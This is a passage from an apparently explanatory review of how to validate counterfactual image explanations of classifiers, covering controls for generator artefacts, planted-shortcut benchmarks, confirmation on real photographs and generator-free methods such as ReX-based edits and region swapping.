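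Generators in this field often share a base model or training data. LANCE, TIME and PRISM all use versions of Stable Diffusion. RadEdit's generator has a different text encoder, but it was trained partly on CheXpert, as PRISM's was. Both generators also associate diseases with the devices that treat them. PRISM removed pacemakers along with enlarged hearts, and RadEdit's generator removed chest drains along with pneumothorax when no mask protected the drains. If both gave the same result for a cardiomegaly classifier, the pacemaker could still be the cause. A better second generator would have different training data, preferably from hospitals where the suspected features occur together less often.

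If a second generator gives a different result, the first finding may still be correct, because the second generator may be unable to produce the relevant feature. In the StylEx comparison, for example, the standard GAN changed none of the retinal classifier's predictions, although the classifier did respond to signs of disease that StylEx could produce.

### Several random seeds

Many generators start from random noise, so the same request can produce a different edit each time. Repeating the request with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise, shows whether an effect depends on one particular seed.

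For an average over many images, additional seeds help less than additional images. If the effect varies between images with standard deviation σ_b and between seeds for the same image with σ_w, the standard error for n images with k seeds each is

√(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk))

With n = 100, σ_b = 0.20 and σ_w = 0.10, going from one seed to ten reduces the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.020. Additional seeds help more when the explanation concerns a single image. They don't remove errors that the generator makes every time, such as deleting the pacemaker. Changing the seed does nothing in editors that use no randomness, so the researcher has to vary other settings.

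Researchers should report every attempt, including those that failed. When TIME fails to change the classifier's prediction, it is rerun with stronger settings, for up to four attempts in total when editing smiles. If artefacts alone changed the prediction in 30% of attempts, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 76% of the time. A control edit therefore needs the same number of attempts as the edit it is compared with.

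The randomness in training a generator can matter even more. Monteiro and colleagues trained each autoencoder with five seeds. For the one whose hue error averaged 8.52 points, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.93, so the same design and data gave correlated changes of very different sizes. The five runs in RadEdit probably do not cover this variation. RadEdit's researchers give a single size for each edited set, which suggests they retrained the classifiers and reused the same images.

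### Choosing controls

The controls rule out different explanations, so a researcher should choose them according to which error is most likely.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Passing the image through the generator changed the score | Errors that appear only when something is changed |
| Edit, then undo | The edit destroyed other details for good | Correlated changes that the generator also reverses |
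| Matched irrelevant edit | Any edit of this size would change the score | Correlated changes specific to the relevant edit |
| Separate edit of a feature that also changed | That feature alone caused the effect | Other unnoticed changes, or two features acting together |
| Reference classifier | Artefacts would mislead any classifier | Artefacts that mislead only the target classifier |
| Second generator | The effect comes from one generator's peculiarities | Errors that both generators learned from similar data |
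| Several random seeds | The effect came from one unusual draw | Errors that the generator makes every time |

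## Testing the explanation method on classifiers with a known flaw

Besides using controls to check individual results, researchers can test the explanation method itself by running it on a classifier with a known flaw. They plant a shortcut, for example by adding a copyright tag to most of the smiling faces in the training set, and train a classifier on these images. They then run the method without giving it any information about the tag. A good method should produce edits that add or remove the tag and leave irrelevant features unchanged.

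The method also has to be tested on classifiers without the flaw, because a method that reports a tag for every classifier would pass a test on flawed classifiers alone. As an invented example, suppose one classifier in five relies on a tag, and the method reports a tag for 90% of those. If it also reports one for 60% of the other classifiers, a positive report raises the probability of a real flaw from 20% to only 27%. If it reports one for 4% of the others, the probability rises to 85%.

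### Measuring what the classifier learned

A classifier trained on images that contain a shortcut may not use it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) could measure whether their classifier did, because a program drew all their images. The images show two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers made colour help identify the animal when the leg position was ambiguous. They also gave one animal rounder blocks, but only when the legs already identified it. They then changed one attribute at a time and recorded the change in the trained classifier's score. R² measures how well a straight line predicts this change from the change in the attribute.

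| Attribute | Predictions changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Altering block shape changes hardly more predictions than altering bending, which had no connection with the class. R² distinguishes the two because block shape, unlike bending, tends to push the score in a consistent direction. Since bending does change predictions, an explanation that shows the body bending would not be entirely wrong about this classifier, even though nobody planted that feature.

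### Correlation difference

Jeanneret and colleagues, who developed DiME, criticised earlier tests for using training images in which smiling and gender coincided completely, whereas real datasets contain many partial correlations. They also objected to a common score that rates edits higher for changing fewer attributes, because a method has to change an additional attribute to expose a shortcut.

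Their alternative, the correlation difference, starts from the correlation c_a in the dataset between the target attribute, such as smiling, and another attribute a. A separate classifier then detects the attributes before and after each edit, which gives the correlation c′_a between the changes that the method makes. The measure adds up the gaps:

CD = Σ |c_a − c′_a|

The two correlations are comparable because the correlation between two attributes equals the correlation between their differences across random pairs of images. Taking differences doubles the covariance and both variances, so the correlation stays the same.

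On CelebA, DiME scored 2.30 and an older method, DiVE, scored 2.33, where lower is better. They had looked much further apart by the number of attributes changed, at 3.72 for DiME and 4.63 for DiVE.

However, the correlation difference compares the edits with the correlations in the dataset, not with what the classifier learned. Suppose smiling people in the dataset often wear earrings, but the classifier uses only the mouth. An accurate explanation would leave the earrings unchanged, and the measure would penalise it. A generator that adds earrings to smiling faces because it has learned the correlation would score better. The measure can therefore reward the correlated changes that a researcher wants to exclude.

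### Comparing counterfactual methods on planted shortcuts

Bender and colleagues tested ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own smoothed-surrogate method on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In the simplest test, the class depends on the brightness of a small square. The background usually has matching brightness and covers far more pixels, so the classifier learned to use the background. Another classifier learned from faces in which a copyright tag accompanied smiling, and a third from cancerous tissue samples that all came from one hospital and benign samples that all came from another.

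For the squares, the researchers divided the rate at which edits changed the background by the rate at which the background outweighed the square in the classifier's decisions. A result of 100% means the edits changed the background as often as they should have.

They also simulated a user who knows the right answers. If an edit changes the classifier's label but not the true class, this user returns the image to the training set with its original label. The researchers retrain the classifier and test it on images without the planted correlation. The gain is the share of its errors that disappear:

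gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

| Method | Squares: labels changed | Squares: background rate | Squares: gain | Tag: gain | Hospital: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | −3.3% | 8.3% | 16.3% |
| Smoothed surrogate | 100.0% | 103.9% | 93.4% | 69.6% | 22.0% |

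The classifier relied on the background, but DiME's background rate was zero because its edits changed the classifier's answer in other ways. A researcher who saw these edits might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned the task properly. A method can also change many labels without finding the shortcut. In the hospital test, DiME changed 93.0% of the labels and the smoothed surrogate only 53.0%, yet retraining on DiME's edits made the classifier slightly worse.

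### Using the explanations to repair the classifier

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turned this retraining into a repair method based on the smoothed surrogate's edits. They used 1,000 images per dataset and a planted correlation of 0.96. They averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier using only the shortcut would score about 50%. Repair raised this average from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% for the copyright tag and from 55.3% to 78.7% for the hospitals.

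Extra training images could improve a classifier even if they explained nothing about it. As a control, the researchers replaced the simulated user with one that accepted or rejected edits at random, and accuracy fell to chance. This shows that correct feedback matters, but not that the edits have to target the classifier's weakness. Their baseline, which used diffusion-edited images made without reference to the classifier, is a better comparison. It reached only 54.9% for the squares but 63.1% for the tag. DiME's edits gave 62.1% for the tag and FastDiME's 60.6%, so for the tag neither was more useful than the baseline.

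The researchers also applied the explanation method to the repaired classifiers. Before the repair, the example edits changed the background of the squares, the copyright tag or, for a hair-colour classifier, the make-up. Afterwards, they changed the square itself, the facial expression or the hair. Since the original images and the explanation method were the same, this difference suggests that the edits depend on what the classifier has learned. However, the evidence consists of a few example images, and the repaired classifiers had trained on the generator's output, which may also have changed how they respond to generated images.

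The older methods' results vary a lot between papers. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports a gain of 8.8% for FastDiME on the squares with a planted correlation of 98%, compared with −3.3% in the original comparison and about 76% when calculated from the accuracies in the repair paper. The smoothed surrogate's gain is at least 88.8% in all three papers. Sidney Bender, one of the smoothed surrogate's developers, is an author of all three, so a test by another group would be valuable.

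Bender and Morik's new method edits an image's embedding in a pretrained model and then decodes the result. Its gain reached as much as 82.6% for the squares, but the method had information about the shortcut from the start, because the pretrained model had learned to predict the four quantities from which the program drew each image, including background brightness. On faces, where the method used a CLIP model instead, its gain was 20.4%, slightly below the smoothed surrogate's 23.4%.

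### Classifiers with random weights

A classifier with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should not look like an explanation of a trained one. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) tests heat maps this way by randomising all of a network's weights at once. *SUNY* (2023) randomises them layer by layer, starting from the top. A heat map that hardly changes fails either test. Such tests are common for heat maps but appear to be rare for counterfactual generators.

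A generator can keep the images realistic even when the classifier's gradients are meaningless, so researchers have to check whether the images still show the target class. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) ran this check on DVCE, a method by Augustin and colleagues that guides the edit with an additional robust classifier. They tried to turn 300 photographs into related classes, such as cheetahs into leopards, using an AlexNet (an early ImageNet network) with random weights. The random network never gave the target label, but trained classifiers recognised the target class in 14% to 23% of the edited images.

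The researchers also ran a trained AlexNet and repeated both tests without the robust classifier. The table shows how often three other classifiers recognised the target class.

| Judge | Random weights, no robust classifier | Random weights, robust classifier | Trained, no robust classifier | Trained, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 1% | 22% | 6% | 43% |
| ConvNeXt | 1% | 17% | 8% | 38% |
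| Swin | 0% | 14% | 10% | 39% |

The robust classifier can evidently produce recognisable features of the target class without help from the classifier that DVCE is supposed to explain. The trained AlexNet also contributes, since the rate with both classifiers is higher than the sum of the two separate rates. These rates are averages over six classes and vary widely between them, so they give only a rough idea of each classifier's share.

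The problem did not show up in image quality, as the FID was 1.18 for the random network and 1.16 for the trained AlexNet. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the target classifier does not give the wanted label, which would remove all the random network's images. But this rule would keep the 99% of the trained AlexNet's edits that got the wanted label, including any whose visible features came from the robust classifier.

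A method could pass the random-weights test by responding to training in general and still give the same explanation for two classifiers with different flaws. A more demanding test would compare a method's explanations of two classifiers with the same design, one trained on images with the planted correlation and the other on similar images without it.

### An agent that searches for the shortcut

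Counterfactual methods require a person to work out what the edits have in common. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this task to a language model. Their agent, SAIA, can retrieve the real photographs that a classifier scores highest, generate and edit images, and read the classifier's scores. To test a hypothesis, it generates images with and without the suspected attribute. If the scores of the two sets do not differ clearly, it starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

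The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models covering 18 types of attribute, such as colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They built each model by combining an existing object detector with a check for an attribute, rather than by training it to use a shortcut. The model lowers the detector's score if the attribute is missing. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

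The researchers tested each description by generating ten images that should score high if the description is correct and ten that should score low, then counting the correct predictions. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and did better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. In a separate test, a language model compared the descriptions with the true ones. When the reliance was strong, the language model chose SAIA's descriptions over those of its competitors in 59% to 62% of cases, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

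SAIA formed its hypotheses partly from real photographs, but the benchmark's prediction score used only generated images. A consistent generator error could therefore make a wrong description look accurate. The researchers also used real images to check five findings about two public models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. All five effects had the same direction as in generated images, but their sizes differed. A classroom setting raised CLIP's score for "teacher" by 0.05 in generated images and 0.02 in real ones. For YOLOv8's reliance on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, the difference was 0.21 in generated images and 0.42 in real ones.

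Li and colleagues also sabotaged the generator by replacing half of SAIA's prompts with empty text, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, a tie detector relied on the presence of a man, and they controlled how often the generator drew "a person" as a man. SAIA found the reliance at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator was skewed towards men. A bias shared by the generator and the classifier is harder to discover because the generator seldom produces the contrasting case unless the agent prompts for it.

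SAIA can find one shortcut and miss another. Ten further models relied on two attributes each. SAIA identified both attributes in four out of five cases when the model required both, but in only one out of five when either was sufficient, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

### What people conclude from the images

An explanation can contain the right feature and still mislead the person viewing it. Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people which attributes mattered to their classifier of invented animals, and analysed 192 of the responses. One group saw counterfactual images, while another saw ordinary images from the dataset, sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the share of correct answers.

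| Attribute | Counterfactual images | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Body posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background colour | 79.0% | 95.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactual images helped people find the planted colour shortcut but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. The edits changed the background by only 0.045 on the program's scale, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 62 people in this group, 21 mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

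This happened even though the study had no separate generator. The classifier was an invertible network, so the researchers could turn an altered internal code directly back into an image. A diffusion model usually makes larger unrequested changes, which could mislead more people. The sorted images are also a useful baseline for other tests with planted flaws, since they are easy to produce and contain no editing errors.

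### From planted shortcuts to unknown ones

Most planted shortcuts are simple, visible and easy to draw. A copyright tag, for example, always appears in the same corner. In SAIA's benchmark, another model has to recognise each attribute, usually from a short text description, so the attributes are also easy to name in a prompt. Success on such features is weak evidence that a method would find a faint scanner grain or a texture that has no name.

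The smoothed surrogate's gain was 93.4% for the squares but 22.0% for the hospitals, a more realistic shortcut in which scanners and staining produce less obvious differences. The accuracies in the repair paper imply a gain of about 52% for the hospitals, which is still well below the gain for the squares. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the subtlety of the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

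A method can also miss a shortcut because its generator cannot reproduce it. PRISM lost the small text in the corners of X-rays, so a test with a large tag would not show whether it could reveal a small marker there. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that DiME does not preserve the exact shape of pendants and hands. A method can also miss one of two features that overlap in the image. According to Bender and Morik, the smoothed surrogate can produce different explanations of one image only by changing separate regions, because it locks the areas it has already changed. If make-up and skin texture both affect a classifier, the surrogate may show only one of them.

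Naturally occurring shortcuts make a more realistic test when the correct feature is known. The repair study by Bender and colleagues included 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier had to sort into two stages of growth. The number of cell layers defines the stage, but follicles also tend to get larger as they develop, and size alone gives the correct stage for 82% of the images. The example edits changed the follicle's size before repair and its inner cells afterward, and average accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. But size is still an easy feature to see and draw.

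For an audit of a particular classifier, the most useful planted shortcut is one that resembles the suspected flaw. A researcher worried about scanner grain could add grain to one class of training images at several strengths and train a classifier on each set. Comparing each classifier's outputs on the same test images with and without grain, added without a generator, would show which classifiers had learned to use it. A null edit would show whether the generator preserves the grain. The researcher could then report the faintest grain that the explanation method reveals. If the method misses grain that a classifier clearly uses, then finding no grain in the audited classifier's explanations is not evidence that the classifier does not use it.

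## Confirming a finding on real images or without a generator

A method that reveals planted shortcuts can still be wrong about a new classifier, whose actual shortcuts are not known in advance. It is safest to treat a finding from generated images as a hypothesis and test it on real ones. Photographs contain no generator errors, so if the classifier makes the predicted mistake on them, the generator cannot be the cause. Some researchers avoid generators altogether and build counterfactual images from real pixels.

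### From disagreement to real photographs

Augustin and colleagues searched for generated images on which two classifiers disagree, then followed these up with real images. One classifier was the zero-shot CLIP model that labels spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon" and waffles "waffle iron". It was not trained on ImageNet's labels. The other, ConvNeXt-B, was trained on them. Each search started from an ordinary Stable Diffusion image of the class and moved away from typical images, because the classifiers hardly disagree when both recognise the object.

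For "steel arch bridge", the search produced stone bridges, and for "space bar" it produced those words in front of a picture of outer space. Like the spoons and the waffles, these images match parts of the class name without showing the object. The researchers concluded that the errors probably come from how CLIP represents multi-word names. They got the same kinds of images when they replaced ConvNeXt-B with a different ImageNet classifier, so the errors are not peculiar to ConvNeXt-B.

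They then looked for matching photographs in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web, with queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". For the spoons and the stone bridges, they found many photographs with the same wrong label. The result for waffles was less clear, because ConvNeXt-B also labelled some of them "waffle iron" with high confidence. It had probably learned the association from ImageNet, so this mistake is not specific to CLIP. For "space bar", the search returned only a few matching photographs.

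### What the retrieved photographs leave open

The photographs show that CLIP makes these mistakes on real images, but not how often. If, hypothetically, CLIP mislabeled 1% of photographs of metal spoons on wooden tables and LAION-5B contained 100,000 such photographs, CLIP would mislabel 1,000 of them, more than enough to fill a page with examples.

The search tool probably made the mistakes look more common than they are. It compares CLIP embeddings and returns the photographs closest to the query. The query about the spoon on the wooden table contains both words of "wooden spoon", so the top results are likely to be unusually close to that class name too. The CLIP classifier was also trained on LAION-2B, a part of the same collection, so its training data may have included some of these photographs. A researcher could avoid both problems by using photographs from another collection and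 searching for them by human-written tags.

Someone also has to check whether the spoon in each photograph is wooden. If a wooden spoon is on a wooden table, CLIP's label is correct. If the spoon is metal, the table still may not have caused the label, because CLIP might call many metal spoons wooden whatever surface they are on. Photographs of metal spoons on stone or steel surfaces would show whether it does.

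The stone bridges provide better evidence. ImageNet has a class for them, "viaduct", and Augustin and colleagues found that CLIP labels 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". Those photographs were not selected for CLIP's errors, so 14% is a fair estimate of the error rate for ImageNet's viaducts. The estimate is imprecise because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and seven errors out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 27%.

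Real photographs can have wrong labels too. The researchers examined the mistakes of another ImageNet classifier, which was about 90% accurate, and found that most were due to ambiguous or incorrect labels. So the seven viaduct photographs are worth checking, in case any of them shows a steel bridge.

### Comparing photographs with and without the suspected cause

Using images generated by Imagen, Wiles and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier tends to label flies on flowers "bee" and crayfish in nets "chainlink fence". They repeated the test with DALL·E 2, another image generator, and then with photographs from Google Image Search, collecting 30 for each of the queries "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

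| Images | Plain flies labelled "bee" | Flies on flowers labelled "bee" | Plain crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | Crayfish in nets labelled "chainlink fence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Photographs | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies widely. Errors may be counted differently from row to row, which could explain some of the variation. Even so, researchers cannot use a generator to measure how often the classifier mistakes flies for bees.

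The photographs support the hypothesis less firmly than they appear to in the table. If nets made no difference, all four "chainlink fence" errors would still fall among the photographs with nets 5.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the two "bee" errors is 25%. Both results would occur together by chance about 1.4% of the time, so at least one of the two effects is probably real.

A test of this size also cannot rule out a rare error. If the classifier mislabelled 1.73% of real photographs of crayfish in nets, as it did with Imagen's images, a set of 30 photographs would contain no such error 59% of the time. The number of photographs should therefore depend on the error rate in the generated images. At a rate of 1.73%, a researcher needs 172 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

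### When generated images hide a bias

A researcher who tests only the failures found with a generator will miss any that the generator hid. Sirotkin and colleagues measured this kind of error by running the same bias tests on images of real and synthetic people. They used a CLIP model to classify each person as a man or a woman. They recorded recall, the share of each group that the model classified correctly, and self-similarity, the average similarity between the embeddings of people in the same group. Higher self-similarity means the model represents the group as less varied.

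They compared photographs from Conceptual Captions, a web collection, with their own skin-only edits of those photographs and with the fully synthetic Social Counterfactuals.

| Images | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap in points | Self-similarity, men | Self-similarity, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 | 0.433 | 0.504 | 0.071 |
| Only the skin redrawn | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.067 |
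| Fully synthetic | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.019 |

An audit based on the fully synthetic images would have found almost no difference in recall. Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that their locally edited images reproduce the model's bias more faithfully, which is true for both self-similarity and recall. But an audit based on the edited images would still have found only 34% of the gap in recall, compared with 94% of the gap in self-similarity.

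The recall gap shrinks because the generated people are easier to classify, which leaves so few errors that the difference between the groups has to be small. The researchers acknowledge that their generator may add make-up to women and beards to men, and that it gives everyone in a picture the same gender. A real photograph of a man, by contrast, may show him from behind or next to a woman.

The ratio of the error rates gives a different impression from the gap between them. The model misclassified men 3.0 times as often as women in the real photographs and 2.8 times as often in the edited ones. In the synthetic images the ratio was nearly 7, but this figure is imprecise because the error rate for women was only 0.08%. Reporting both the ratio and the gap makes a researcher less likely to mistake an easy test for an unbiased model.

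The real photographs are also an imperfect standard. Conceptual Captions has no verified labels, so some of the apparent errors on men may be errors in the data. Real men and women also differ in their clothes and surroundings, which contributes to the gap measured on real photographs. The edited versions of a photograph share both, so the gap measured on them mostly excludes this effect.

### When real images and edits disagree

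Features that occur together in photographs cause a similar problem in medicine. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, studied six classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained a diffusion model with a separate setting for each of the seven features on a dermatologists' checklist, such as irregular pigmentation or visible blood vessels. They raised one setting at a time and recorded the change in each classifier's raw melanoma score. For comparison, they fitted a linear model to predict the classifiers' scores on 969 real images from the features in those images.

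The two analyses gave nearly opposite results. On real images, blood vessels had the largest effect for all six classifiers, and regression structures (pale, scar-like areas where a lesion has faded) lowered the score. In the generated images, raising the blood-vessel setting increased the score by only 0.29 on average, while regression structures raised it by 2.17 and pigmentation by 2.77.

Neither analysis isolates a single feature. In real images the features occur together, so the weights a linear model assigns to them depend on the images as much as on the classifier. The generator also makes correlated changes. Its pigmentation setting increased a bluish-white haze over the lesion more than it increased pigmentation.

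Rahman and colleagues then estimated how much each measured change contributed to the score. In the blood-vessel edits, the vessels raised the score by 0.40 to 1.25, but the same edits weakened other features, which lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. So the classifiers do respond to blood vessels, as the real images suggested, and the generator had partly hidden this response. The disagreement over regression structures remained unexplained. The regression-structure finding also didn't carry over to six classifiers with different training data. Only one of them clearly responded to that edit, though all six responded to pigmentation.

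Matching can make real images more informative. Rahman and colleagues paired images that differed strongly in one feature but hardly at all in the other six, and used the pairs to train test classifiers. An auditor could also compare an existing classifier's scores within each pair. The supply of images limits this approach. When Rahman and colleagues matched on a second model's labels, they found only 37 pairs for regression structures in a training set drawn from thousands of images.

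Agreement between real and edited images is stronger evidence than either alone, because the two have different weaknesses. Earlier researchers had concluded from the photographs that excite one neuron in an ImageNet classifier that the neuron responds to something other than the fiddler crabs in them. But photographs of crabs on beaches cannot separate the effect of the crab from that of the sand. Augustin and colleagues edited such a photograph to excite the neuron more, which added sand and left the crab almost unchanged. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the sand. An editing artefact could have caused that change, but its agreement with the earlier finding would then be a coincidence.

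### Counterfactual images without a generator

Kelly and colleagues object that a generative explanation uses one black box to explain another. Their alternative takes its pixel values from explanations of the classifier's output on real images. These explanations come from ReX, a tool that finds the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the classification. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them with a fixed value (usually zero), and checks which combinations leave the classification unchanged. It then subdivides the parts that matter, repeats the process from many random starting divisions, and ranks the pixels by their influence.

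Before the audit, the researchers run ReX on every training image that the classifier labels as diseased. For an image labelled healthy, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image that is closest to the healthy one, pixel by pixel.
2. List the distinct pixel values in its explanation.
3. Place a small rectangular mask on the healthy image, at the position of the explanation in the diseased one. A clinician can also choose the position.
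4. Move each pixel under the mask a small step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Take larger steps until the label changes or the image has moved too far from the original. In the latter case, start again with a larger mask.

The procedure has no random element, and a user can trace every change to a real image. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that two existing classifiers had labelled healthy. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. With distance measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans at a limit of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin images at a limit of 0.48.

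A GAN and a diffusion model also changed the label, but they usually altered the image much more. The GAN's edited images resembled one another more than the originals did, which suggests that it made much the same change to every patient's image. When the researchers allowed larger distances, both generators changed the label on more of the skin images than the new method did.

This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of removing the generator from the benefit of using a mask. Both generative methods could redraw the whole image, whereas the new method changes only a small region. Methods such as RadEdit and MaskDiME restrict a generator's changes to a region, so a comparison with one of them would be fairer.

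### Whether real pixel values remove the confound

Kelly and colleagues state that their method eliminates the confounding effects of a generator. This is correct for correlated changes, because the method has no generator that could erase a chest drain along with a collapsed lung, or add glossy skin when making a face look younger.

An image made of real pixel values can still be unrealistic. Shuffling all the pixels of a brain scan, for example, produces random noise, even though every value comes from a real scan. The method transfers pixel values without their arrangement, so it does not copy the shape or texture of a tumour. The result can be a rectangle of slightly altered brightness, which no disease produces, and such an image is off-manifold, just as a generator's can be.

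The same problem affects the explanations that supply the values. ReX measures how the classifier responds to scans partly covered by black blocks, and the classifier was probably not trained on any such images. The result also depends on the nearest diseased image. The researchers acknowledge that the method has fewer changes to choose from if the collection lacks some kinds of disease.

To test whether the values matter, the researcher would run a matched control using the same algorithm, masks and step sizes but values from another healthy scan. If those edits changed the label just as often, the classifier would be responding to the patch and not to anything specific to tumours.

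### Whether an audit needs plausible images

Kelly and colleagues would accept some of this criticism but deny that it matters, since they hold that an audit does not need clinically plausible images. They add that the many other changes in a realistic image can hide the evidence the classifier uses.

Research on adversarial examples established that nearly every neural network changes its answer in response to some small, meaningless change in its input. Suppose one classifier recognises tumours by their shape and another by scanner grain, and adding a small bright rectangle changes the answer of both. An auditor who saw only the rectangles could not tell which classifier to trust. The test would be useful if the classifiers required rectangles of different sizes, since this would rank them by fragility.

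Sometimes the auditor wants to measure fragility. A hospital that worries about damaged files, implants or unusual scanner settings has reason to care about any small change that alters a diagnosis. Explaining why the classifier misses tumours in ordinary patients still requires plausible images.

An implausible edit can still suggest a hypothesis to test on real images. Kelly and colleagues show a scan with a tumour that the classifier missed, and a small edit that changes its output to "tumour". If such edits usually brighten the tumour, the classifier may be missing faint ones. The tumours in this collection of scans have already been outlined, so a researcher could compare the brightness of detected and missed tumours in the original images. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find the edited images useful.

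### Swapping regions between real images

An older approach copies whole regions, which preserves some of the arrangement as well as the values. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues start with two photographs that the classifier labels as different birds, such as a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. They look for the fewest regions of the first photograph that they must replace with regions of the second to change its label. In their example, they replace the beak.

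They make the exchange inside the classifier. The first part of the network, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region. The second part turns the grid into class scores. The combined grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others, P rearranges the cells of the second photograph so that any cell can go anywhere, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in a. The algorithm tries every possible single replacement, keeps the one that most raises the score of the new class, and repeats this until the label changes. On a 16 × 16 grid, each round involves 65,536 trials. A faster version based on gradients found the same solution in about 80% of cases.

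Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because they come directly from the target classifier. The numbers in every cell come from a real photograph, but the combination of cells may not correspond to any photograph. Each cell also reflects the area around its region, so the copied cell represents a beak on a cormorant's head while its neighbours represent an auklet's head. The search for the best replacement could favour a cell because of such a mismatch, and nobody can check for this by eye, since no image I* exists.

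A researcher could instead paste the pixels and run the whole classifier on the result. The picture would have a visible seam, and the new beak might have the wrong size or lighting. Kelly and colleagues tried simple pasting as a baseline, inserting the explanation from the nearest diseased image. This changed the label of many skin images, but in the examples they show, it replaced the entire lesion.

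An unrestricted search can also replace a head with a wing, which tells the viewer little about how two birds differ. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) therefore require both regions to show the same part of the bird, and they search several photographs of the other class instead of one. They report that the explanations are 27% more consistent in matching parts and that the method is about ten times as fast as a competing one. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) points out that region swapping needs only ordinary images of other classes, which existing datasets can supply.

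Region swapping is most useful for features with a definite location, such as beaks. A copied cell includes everything in that part of the photograph, such as the sky behind a beak, so the researcher should repeat the search with several photographs that have different backgrounds. The method is a poor choice for lighting or scanner grain, which affect the whole image.

### When no real image of the case exists

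Researchers sometimes give up on real images too early. Even a small set can be enough to confirm a severe flaw. The real test set for RadEdit contained only 16 X-rays with a chest drain and no collapsed lung, but a classifier that labeled 90% of such X-rays correctly would get at least 8 of the 16 wrong less than once in 10,000 tests. Sixteen images are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, so the generated images remain useful for exploring the flaw in detail.

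For everyday objects, a researcher can stage the photograph. Augustin and colleagues mention an earlier project that used a 3D simulator to find scenes that a classifier misclassified, then rebuilt those scenes in the real world to confirm the errors. To test the hypothesis about wooden spoons, a researcher could photograph 20 metal spoons on a wooden table and again on a steel counter, with the same camera and lighting. Suppose CLIP labels six of the spoons "wooden spoon" only on the table, and none only on the counter. If the surface made no difference, the chance of all six differing in that direction would be 1 in 64.

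Staging photographs gives the researcher the control of image editing without a generator, but it has its own artefacts. One kitchen, one camera and 20 spoons are a narrow sample, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Many changes are also impossible to stage, such as adding a tumour to a patient.

If a scene is too costly to stage, the next best option is to test its parts. For the half-flooded fire engine, a researcher could collect photographs of flooded cars and of fire engines with their lower halves hidden. If the classifier labels both correctly, the combination could still cause an error. But if it fails on the partly hidden fire engines, the water in the generated image probably didn't cause the original error.

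### Expert review

Experts can name the differences between images more precisely than a general viewer and judge which ones make medical sense. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists examine edited images for five classifiers of skin lesions, including two from smartphone apps. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections.

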